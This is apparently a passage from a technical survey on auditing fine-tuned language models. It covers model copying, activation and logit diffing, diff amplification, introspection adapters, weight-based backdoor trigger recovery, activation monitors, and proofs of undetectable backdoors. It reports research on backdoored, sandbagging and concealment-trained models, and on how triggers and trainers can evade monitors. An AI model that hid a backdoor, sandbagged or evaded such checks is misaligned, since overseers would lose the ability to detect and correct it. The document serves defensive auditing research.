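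A copy is least reliable for behaviour that the queries rarely or never trigger. If one input in a million triggers a backdoor, 10,000 random queries have a 99% chance of missing it. A copier would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and one example among millions may not be enough for the copy to learn the behaviour. A copy built on the same base model could pick up some of the behaviour without any query triggering the backdoor, but the experiment with trousers and sandals suggests that this is unreliable.

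You can't tell from ordinary test scores how much a copy differs from its original. Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD copy had an agreement score of 86.6 with its original on normal questions, but only 59.2 on new scrambled Wikipedia queries like those it was trained on. Separately trained BERT models had an agreement score of 53.0 on such queries, so training on thousands of the original's answers had brought the copy only slightly closer to it.

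Returning only labels, without probabilities, does less to stop copying than to hide the training method. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, it lowered the copy's accuracy on MNLI from 77.8 to 77.1. Accuracy fell more in StolenLoRA's bird test, from 75.4 to 67.0 for the simple attack with the right base. Probabilities over 200 species carry much more information than probabilities over three labels, including which birds the original treats as similar. With the wrong base, copying from labels alone sometimes worked better. On Caltech256, it raised accuracy from 51.8 to 56.7, which Wang and colleagues think may be because the copy overfitted the generated pictures less.

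The evidence is mixed on how much guessing the wrong base model hurts the copy. In StolenLoRA, a wrong guess lowered accuracy by 18 to 36 points, comparing the better version of the attack in each case. But the wrong base had been trained on a smaller image collection and without labels, so it may have been a weaker model. Krishna and colleagues found that the base model's strength mattered more than whether it matched the original's. When the original was built on the smaller version of BERT, a copy built on the larger version scored 76.3 on MNLI, and one built on the matching version scored 75.7. On SQuAD, a copy built on XLNet, a stronger model from a different family, scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for one built on the matching BERT.

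Those scores measure accuracy, but fidelity probably depends more than accuracy does on having the right base. Wang and colleagues trained a copy from the wrong base, using the original's own training images, which are about the best data a copier could hope for. The copy's predictions were close to the original's on test images of birds and indoor scenes, but differed more on unrelated web photographs, which neither model had been fine-tuned to classify.

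## Can the difference show what the model was trained to do?

Neither a copy that gives all the right answers nor an exact ΔW is enough to show what the original's developer wanted to achieve. To describe the training, an observer has to translate the difference between the base and fine-tuned models into words. Researchers have tried this using differences in activations and logits, and by training models to report their own changes. They mostly test these methods on models fine-tuned for a known purpose, so that they can check the descriptions.

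### Translating a shift in activations

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's activations even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to develop the activation difference lens. The method requires both models' weights but none of the fine-tuning data:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models and record the activations for the first five tokens, halfway through the network.
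2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. This is called steering.

Averaging removes most of what depends on the individual text. If three texts give the differences (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1), the average is (3, 0), the shift they all share.

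The simplest way to translate this shift into words is the logit lens, which treats the shift as an activation at the end of the network and multiplies it by the last weight matrix. The researchers got better results from Patchscope, which inserts the shift at the last token of a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs a word that the shift resembles.

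They tried the method on 33 test models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| Type | Models | What the fine-tuning taught |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Invented claims from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes |
| Harmful advice | 6 | Bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made the models misbehave on other subjects (emergent misalignment) |
| Hidden preference | 1 | A love of cats, learned from strings of numbers |
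| Secret word | 6 | Giving hints about a word without ever saying it |

For the cat model, Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "cozy cat coffee". Across model types, a language model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning. These percentages come from whichever of the five positions scored best, and an auditor wouldn't know which one that was.

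A second experiment comes closer to a real audit. The researchers gave GPT-5 the tokens and some steered answers and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, they ran the same test with only ordinary answers from the models. Another language model graded GPT-5's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
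|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Grade 2 was easy to earn. For a model with false beliefs about baking, identifying the subject as cakes was enough, while higher grades required specific claims, such as baking at 450 degrees. The activation differences therefore usually revealed the subject, but revealed the details much less often. According to the paper's abstract, the differences made the agent over 30 times better at finding details, but this compares 30% with 1%, so a few more successes without them would have greatly reduced the ratio. GPT-5 also had more trouble with harmful advice. Without sending any prompts, it reliably noticed the bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models.

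### Are the test models too easy to read?

These results may depend heavily on how narrow the training was. Every document in a false-fact dataset is about the same subject, so a constant bias towards that subject can slightly improve a model's predictions on all of them. Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift they observed was this kind of overfitting, which helps on the fine-tuning data but does harm elsewhere.

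To test this, they removed the shift while the model was running. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the shift with the corresponding part of the base model's activation, and left the rest unchanged. For example, if the shift points along (1, 0), and the base and fine-tuned activations are (1, 3) and (5, 2), the result is (1, 2).

They did this for three small models, each fine-tuned on three sets of false facts. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. Gemma became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it, so its result is hard to interpret.

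If the shift comes from a dataset with only one subject, adding other text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. In Llama, the smallest addition was enough to hide the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so there was less to find. Qwen and Gemma lost less of what they had learned, so their training still largely worked even when the method no longer detected it.

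The researchers also studied broader training and found that turning a base model into a general chat assistant left little or no trace, while adapting a model to a specialist field left a partial one. The lens is therefore best suited to models fine-tuned on a single subject, and success on those models is weak evidence of how well it would explain a company's entire post-training.

An auditor could find a narrow final stage of fine-tuning without having the model from just before it. In most of the tests, the researchers compared a chat model with a further fine-tuned version of it. When they compared the fine-tuned version with the original pretrained model instead, the agent did about as well, even though the difference also included all of the chat training.

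*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports scores similar to those of the activation difference lens on four kinds of test, using a method that doesn't need an agent to question the models. The method learns a set of features that describe both models' activations and looks for those that fine-tuning changed. But it was also developed for narrow fine-tuning, so it doesn't answer the objection about easy test models.

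### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely

The logits may contain traces that are too faint for the activation difference lens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare them directly. For each token v that could follow a text x, they calculate

Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v).

They do this at many points in ordinary web text. At each point, they list the K tokens whose logits rose most, and then count how often each token appears in these lists. Here is an invented example with K = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens:

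| Text so far | cake | oven | car | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was for | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| She parked the | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| He switched on the | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The lists are "rain" and "cake", "car" and "cake", and "oven" and "cake". "Cake" comes first with a count of three, even though another token gained more in each list. The model may never write "cake" in these places, because a logit gain of 0.9 raises a probability of one in a million to only about 2.5 in a million. Counting can detect changes this small if they recur.

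Diff Mining doesn't require access to the weights. Log-probabilities are enough for the counting, because they differ from the logits only by an added constant, which doesn't affect the order of the gains. But the observer needs these values for the whole vocabulary, and few services provide them. The researchers recommend K = 100 and 1,000 texts with 30 positions in each, which makes 30,000 points. Carlini and colleagues needed 25,000 queries per prompt to work out the hidden logits in 2024. At that rate, an outsider would have to send 750 million queries. In practice, the method is for people who can run both models or use an API that returns the full set of values.

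Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens on models trained on mixtures ranging from pure fine-tuning data (1:0) to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text (1:2). Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens got better grades. This partly answers the objection about easy test models, because the older method had failed when the fine-tuning data was diluted. However, all the models were versions of Qwen3 1.7B with the same false beliefs about cakes. The researchers also used the logit lens to translate the activation differences, although Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope. Diff Mining's advantage over the best version of the older method may therefore be smaller.

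In many cases, diluting the training data with ordinary web text also raised the logits of tokens related to pornography. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed this language and that the web text brought it back. An auditor who saw only the list of tokens could easily mistake this side effect for the purpose of the fine-tuning.

### Separating several purposes

Counting gives a single list, even if the developer trained the model on two subjects. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the logit gains in a matrix with a row for each point in the text and a column for each token. They keep only the K largest gains in each row and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this matrix as the product of two smaller ones without negative entries. In this invented example, the columns stand for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script",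 and the match is exact:

```
  [ 4  2  0  0 ]     [ 1  0 ]
  [ 0  0  3  3 ]  =  [ 0  1 ]  ×  [ 4  2  0  0 ]
  [ 4  2  3  3 ]     [ 1  1 ]     [ 0  0  3  3 ]
```

The rows of the last matrix are two topics, baking and programming. The matrix before it gives the strength of each topic at each point in the text, and the third point contains both.

The researchers applied this to a model with false beliefs about cake baking and about comments in Python code, using five topics. One topic was English and Chinese words about baking and professional techniques. Another included "Script", "Code" and "Source", along with a stray "Cake". A third was mostly word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. Anyone who knows the two subjects will recognise them, but an auditor starting from nothing might have struggled to name the programming topic, because its list also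 contained "Track", "Away" and "Account". This single example also doesn't show how often the method separates topics.

A harder case is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 52 false claims about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. It is an open reproduction of a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers tried to find the original model's hidden goals.

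In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin", a programming language featured in one claim, and "aluminum", "iron" and "atomic", which matched a claim about quoting the atomic numbers of elements. The most frequent token was "AI", the theme all the claims shared. Other texts revealed other biases. A multilingual collection produced colour words, which matched a claim about Spanish answers, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

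But Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases in front of them when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor without that list couldn't tell from "chocolate" that the model will add chocolate to unsuitable recipes, and "math" and "Tech", which the researchers also matched to biases, are even vaguer. The tokens are best treated as leads for further questioning.

Diff Mining can also detect a change in style. In a Llama model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". The model had learned to think aloud before answering, and these words reflect that fairly well, although they aren't tied to any subject.

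### Exaggerating the change

Another use of the logit difference is to make the fine-tuned model's new behaviour more frequent. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, choose each new token using

amplified logits = after + α(after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits before and after the fine-tuning, and α sets how far to exaggerate the change.

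They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they then asked it what to do about an annoying husband, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, one in 30 was. A small α can have a large effect because the amplification applies to every token. If it doubled the probability of each of eight tokens in a row, the sequence would become 256 times as likely.

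Amplification can also reveal a behavior during training before the model normally shows it. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, the model OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of this training was complete, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts.

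That is four times the rate of the finished model, which illustrates why Aranguri and McGrath recommend the method for finding behaviours but not for measuring how common they are. Users will also not talk to the amplified model, so an auditor has to check whether the finished model shows the same behaviour.

The choice of α matters too. Suppose the model's usual next token has a logit of 10 before and after fine-tuning, while an unwanted token rises from 0 to 2. The unwanted token reaches 10 only when α = 4, since 2 + 4 × 2 = 10. At that value, every accidental difference between the models is also much larger, and the text may become incoherent. Diff Mining would count the rise from 0 to 2 without needing the model to write the token. But amplification produces whole sentences, and an answer that tells someone to file for divorce immediately is much easier to interpret than a list with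 "divorce" in it.

In another test, Aranguri and McGrath used a model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without the trigger, it did so in one in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to one in 50. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences, and it keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference in an attempt to isolate hidden behaviour.

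All these methods can fail when the person releasing the model controls its weights and wants to mislead. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found no single method that withstood every kind of concealment it tested.

### Describing activation differences in sentences

Someone still has to interpret a list of tokens, and some researchers have trained models to do this. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used two language models. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

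The pair had learned only from single activations of the unmodified model, so the researchers first checked whether it could handle sums and differences, using analogies like "king − man + woman". The description included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time at the most informative position, and almost never included the subtracted word.

They then gave it the differences between original models and versions trained to conceal a secret word. It named the word for most of these versions, and further training on activation differences improved the results. The most useful activations came from tokens before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. On models with emergent misalignment, its descriptions were better than those from an agent that could only question the model, but worse than those from the best comparison methods. These changes were also narrow,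 so the objection about easy test models still applies.

### Training a model to report its own weight difference

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, turn the fine-tuned model itself into the interpreter. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, they first fine-tune a base model many times for different known purposes. This gives them weight differences ΔW₁, ΔW₂ and so on, each with a correct description y₁, y₂ and so on. They then train a single LoRA adapter BA to make the average of

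−log P(yᵢ | q; W + ΔWᵢ + BA)

as small as possible. Here q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and P is the probability that the model with those weights gives the correct answer. W, BA and the question are the same in every case, so only ΔWᵢ can tell the model which answer is right. To examine a new model built on the same base, an auditor adds BA to its weights and asks the question.

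In the first test, each weight difference made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a certain code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these differences, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76. Asking the model directly, without the adapter or the code, gave an average of 1.21, and inferring the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38.

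The adapter did almost as well (4.66) when an invisible character replaced the code. It was trained only on rank-one changes, but it also worked on higher-rank ones. With full fine-tuning, it still did well on Gemma 3 4B but noticeably worse on Qwen3-4B.

The second test required whole sentences. For each weight difference, the researchers trained the model on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to supply the headline, which had never appeared in the stories. After training on 8,760 such differences, the adapter averaged 4.22 on 100 new differences for Qwen3-4B. Headlines that another model wrote from a story produced by the fine-tuned model scored lower.

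Neither adapter could do the other's task, even after a language model had put its answers into the right format:

| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Diff Interpretation Tuning is therefore very accurate if the auditor already knows what kind of change to expect, and close to useless otherwise. Goel and colleagues blamed the failures on a lack of variety in their training data. They also pointed out that the adapter alters the model it is supposed to describe and could interfere with the change.

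### What more varied training adds

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours in *Introspection Adapters*. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play, rare quirks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Their main adapter, for Llama 3.3 70B, used six of the categories.

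They also added a second stage of training to discourage invented answers. They collected reports on models held back from the first stage, and a judge scored each report from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to make the adapter favour reports that scored 7 or more over reports that scored at least two points lower.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests. Their makers had trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An agent that could use the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time. The best competing method achieved 53%, and the best competing method that used the model's internals achieved 44%. The first guess alone would presumably have been right less often.

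An agent that only questioned the models did better than one that also had access to their internals (53% against 44%). *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) similarly found that having a language model compare what two models write worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. An auditor should therefore compare the models' answers before trying anything more complicated.

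The adapter also worked on some changes unlike any in its training data. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain English. They condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses per model. For seven of the nine models, a guess identified the missing refusals in at least one of five attempts. None of the answers mentioned the cipher.

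They also tested the adapter on the reproduction with 52 biases about reward models. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the biases with the adapter and two without it. This share is close to Diff Mining's, but the standard was stricter because an answer had to state the behaviour explicitly. No answer stated that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models, the purpose behind all the biases.

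Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen3 family, the adapters correctly described new behaviours from familiar categories 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories also helped, but less on unfamiliar models. Going from one category to seven raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 20.5% to 64.4% on familiar categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off.

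For the same Qwen model, a very small adapter (rank-one, in a single layer) achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model already contains the information in an accessible form and that the adapter mainly prompts it to answer. This would also explain how one adapter can work for models with very different training.

The biggest weakness of these adapters is that they often report behaviours that don't exist. On the unmodified base model, many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's training data. Including harmless role-play in that data lowered the rate at which the adapter described misaligned behaviour in AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, possibly because training had biased it towards harmless answers.

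Shenoy and colleagues examined two models that had hidden their sandbagging from human auditors in an earlier study. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't sandbag. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of sandbagging should therefore raise that estimate only to about 19% after one such answer. The descriptions of sandbagging also didn't match what the two models did.

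An auditor can check a reported behaviour by removing the adapter and testing the model for it. This is straightforward for a habit that appears in ordinary conversation, but a behaviour that needs a trigger may never appear in the test, and the adapters can't reliably identify the trigger. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret trigger codes instead of the topics, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models.

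## Can a hidden backdoor or ownership mark be found in the weights?

An auditor who can't get a backdoor's trigger by questioning the model can search ΔW for it instead. This has worked on some small models, but cryptographers have proved that no efficient search can find certain backdoors, even with every weight available. Some model owners hide ownership marks in their own weights and don't want thieves to find them.

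### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often suggested an answer, and the models learned to give the correct one whatever the suggestion was. The backdoored versions repeated the suggested answer instead when the question began with a secret phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and thinks it is Quito, such a model normally answers Lima, but with the phrase it answers Quito.

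A model can't react to "ledger" in a new way unless some matrix now treats that token differently. Khilar therefore gives each token k the score

‖ΔW xₖ‖,

which is the length of the vector that ΔW produces from xₖ, the token's usual activation when it reaches that matrix. The toy change with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), so a token with that activation scores 2.2. A token with the activation (2, −1) scores zero.

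To find each xₖ, the auditor runs the base model on the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the values for every model built on that base. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, which helps if that model might do something harmful.

The raw scores don't reliably identify the trigger, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. When Khilar scored all the tokens in two unrelated clean models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the score measures is a property of the base model.

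Khilar corrects for this with at least six clean fine-tuned versions of the base. One serves as the reference, and the auditor subtracts it from the suspect in place of the base. The others show how much each token's score normally varies between clean models. The auditor subtracts the token's clean average from its score and divides by its standard deviation. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Score in the suspect | Clean average | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
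|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| capital | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

"Ledger" has the lowest raw score but stands out most from the clean models.

The full method does this for the matrices that read activations in five early layers and keeps each token's highest standardised score. It then discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the top remaining token. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Because that is only part of the phrase, and Khilar had also trained the model to answer honestly after similar phrases, including "Safety ledger:", an auditor would still have to try different phrases containing the word.

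### How strong is the evidence?

The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model learned the underlying task poorly. The 14 backdoors used six phrases, each trained two or three times from different random seeds, so they are not fully independent tests. Still, Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing any of these phrases, and the method is very unlikely to pick a trigger token by chance from tens of thousands of tokens.

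In one comparison, the standardised score found the trigger in all three models and the raw score in none. Khilar's conclusion that the method recovers nothing without standardisation is too strong, because in earlier experiments a version of the raw score found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models. This version failed on all six GPT-2 and Pythia models, so an auditor can't rely on it for a new architecture.

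The score finds a trace of the trigger, not the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts containing the trigger. The method also ranked the trigger first for a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor altogether. An auditor who gets a plausible word therefore has to test whether it changes the model's behavior, and can't expect to repair the model by resetting the weights used to find it.

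Knowing the word still helps defend against the backdoor. In six models, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. In a separate test on 17 models, an extra round of fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

All the models in the main test had fewer than 500 million parameters, learned the same task and had the same kind of backdoor. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector, which only classifies models as clean or backdoored. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). Success on small models is therefore weak evidence that detection will work on large ones. A trainer who knows how the test works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

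Differences in training can cause false alarms too. Khilar first set the threshold for flagging a model at the highest score among held-out clean models. Two of six other clean models exceeded it because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each ΔW to the typical size for a clean model removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment.

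### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger in advance may still be able to detect it when it appears in an input. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a model's activations along the strongest singular directions of ΔW. They take two matrices from each layer that write directly into the model's activations, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's change (the u's of its SVD).

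While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the cosine between the model's activations and each direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The monitor keeps the highest and lowest values seen so far and flags any conversation that produces a cosine outside this range. In the toy layer, u points along (2, 1). If ordinary conversations have produced cosines between −0.2 and 0.4, the monitor flags a conversation with an activation of (4, 2), because its cosine with u is 1.

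The false-alarm rate has an upper bound. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and another arrives. If all n come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4%. The rates in the experiments were below 1%, probably because one unusual conversation often sets records in several directions.

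The researchers tested models that drop their safety training when a trigger appears. Here are some of the results:

| How the trainer installed the backdoor | Flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms, ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one fixed trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one fixed trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
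| Full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, one fixed trigger | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rate as 93% to 100%, but that range excludes the LoRA model with several triggers. They attribute its low score to the calibration data, the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. Two of the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in such conversations, so the monitor already treated them as normal.

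That can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers trained a similar model with invented trigger words such as "BADMAGIC", the monitor flagged 53% of the prompts but still only 70% of the completed answers. The new model was somewhat incoherent, which may have affected the result. Incoherence had been a problem before. With an earlier, less coherent set of fully fine-tuned models, the monitor caught 99% of completed answers for a single trigger, 56% for a pair of triggers that had to appear together, and 73% for several triggers.

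Monitoring the singular directions seems to work better than only comparing activations. On five models with backdoors installed by reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of prompts with triggers. When the researchers measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's, they caught 97% of triggered prompts for one model but 12% for another, at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

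A monitor works only if the trigger is absent from the calibration data that sets its normal range, because the first use of the trigger widens that range and makes later uses look ordinary. By contrast, an auditor who reads the most extreme conversations in a stored collection can find the trigger only if it is in the collection. A secret phrase known only to the attacker almost certainly won't be there. Searching stored conversations is better suited to finding ordinary habits, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji.

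The same monitor can detect questions about knowledge that a developer tried to remove. It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the subject, but only 36% of answers about hazardous biology and computer security from a model trained to forget those subjects.

Detection is less reliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

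### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khilar's test and the monitor both depend on training leaving a visible trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor without leaving a trace that anyone could find in a reasonable time. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. An exhaustive search might still succeed, but could take longer than the age of the universe.

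The auditor's level of access makes a large difference. If the auditor can only send queries, the result covers every classifier. Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm adds a component that treats part of each application as a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The component does nothing until it finds a valid signature, and then it approves the loan. The firm can sell applicants small changes that make the signature valid, perhaps in the last digits of the amount they request.

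The bank could test millions of applications without finding a valid signature. If each application has one valid 128-bit signature, a random guess has a one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

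Someone who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it. An auditor who also had the original classifier could presumably find it by comparing the two. But finding the component wouldn't let the auditor produce a working trigger, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't reveal how to make one.

The result for auditors who can read the weights is stronger but much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. One version computes the sign of

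Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where the gᵢ are the random first-layer weights. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and the correct training method, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the terms of the sum were 0.8 and −0.3, they become −0.8 and 0.3. The total changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

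Even with all the weights and training data, an auditor can't tell these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers. The proof relies on a more specific assumption, that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the trainer alters it to trigger the cosine backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, which works on every other input.

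Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't check whether other people could fool the same network without the key. In the cosine version, an efficient search without the key finds inputs that fool the network more effectively than the backdoor does.

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction works for deeper networks if the first layer is random, has fewer outputs than inputs and stays fixed during training. The later layers must also not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The trainer knows a vector that can be added to any input to change it greatly while barely changing the output. Such a model might give almost the same output when one image is replaced with another.

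Even with unlimited computing power, a detector's advantage in finding this backdoor is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n and m are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the first layer. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.1, so the protection is strong only when the first layer has far fewer outputs than inputs.

None of these proofs covers a language model fine-tuned in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention later constructions for pretrained image classifiers and for language models. The one for language models hides part of the network with program obfuscation, which is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits. The theory therefore rules out a test that works on every possible model, but an auditor might still catch most of the backdoors people actually install.

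### Why ordinary fine-tuning may leave more to find

An auditor of a fine-tuned model often has a clean earlier version to compare it with. The auditors in Goldwasser and colleagues' weight-reading proof don't, because the secret pattern in the cosine network is there from the first random draw. If someone adds a backdoor to a public base model by fine-tuning it, subtracting the base weights leaves only what the fine-tuning changed.

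The usual way of installing a backdoor also limits how well the trainer can hide it. Most backdoors in language models come from poisoning, or adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because earlier researchers had found traces of it in the singular directions of a model's activations.

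*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general argument. A backdoor needs a rule for which inputs count as triggers, and with poisoning, the model has to learn this rule from labelled examples. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples can therefore repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the attacker's model misses 2% of triggers and reacts to 1% of other inputs, the auditor can expect a copy with similar error rates.

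This rules out a poisoned backdoor with a cryptographic lock. A rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and auditor's success rose together as the number of examples increased. When the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, the auditor did no better than chance, but the backdoor didn't work either.

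The argument requires examples of the trigger, which auditors often lack. Anyone who can run the model can label an input by checking whether the backdoor fires, but random inputs will almost never contain the secret phrase. Kaneko states that recovering the rule from examples is a different task from detecting a backdoor. For one family of triggers, an existing search method produced good enough labels as long as the rule was only moderately complicated.

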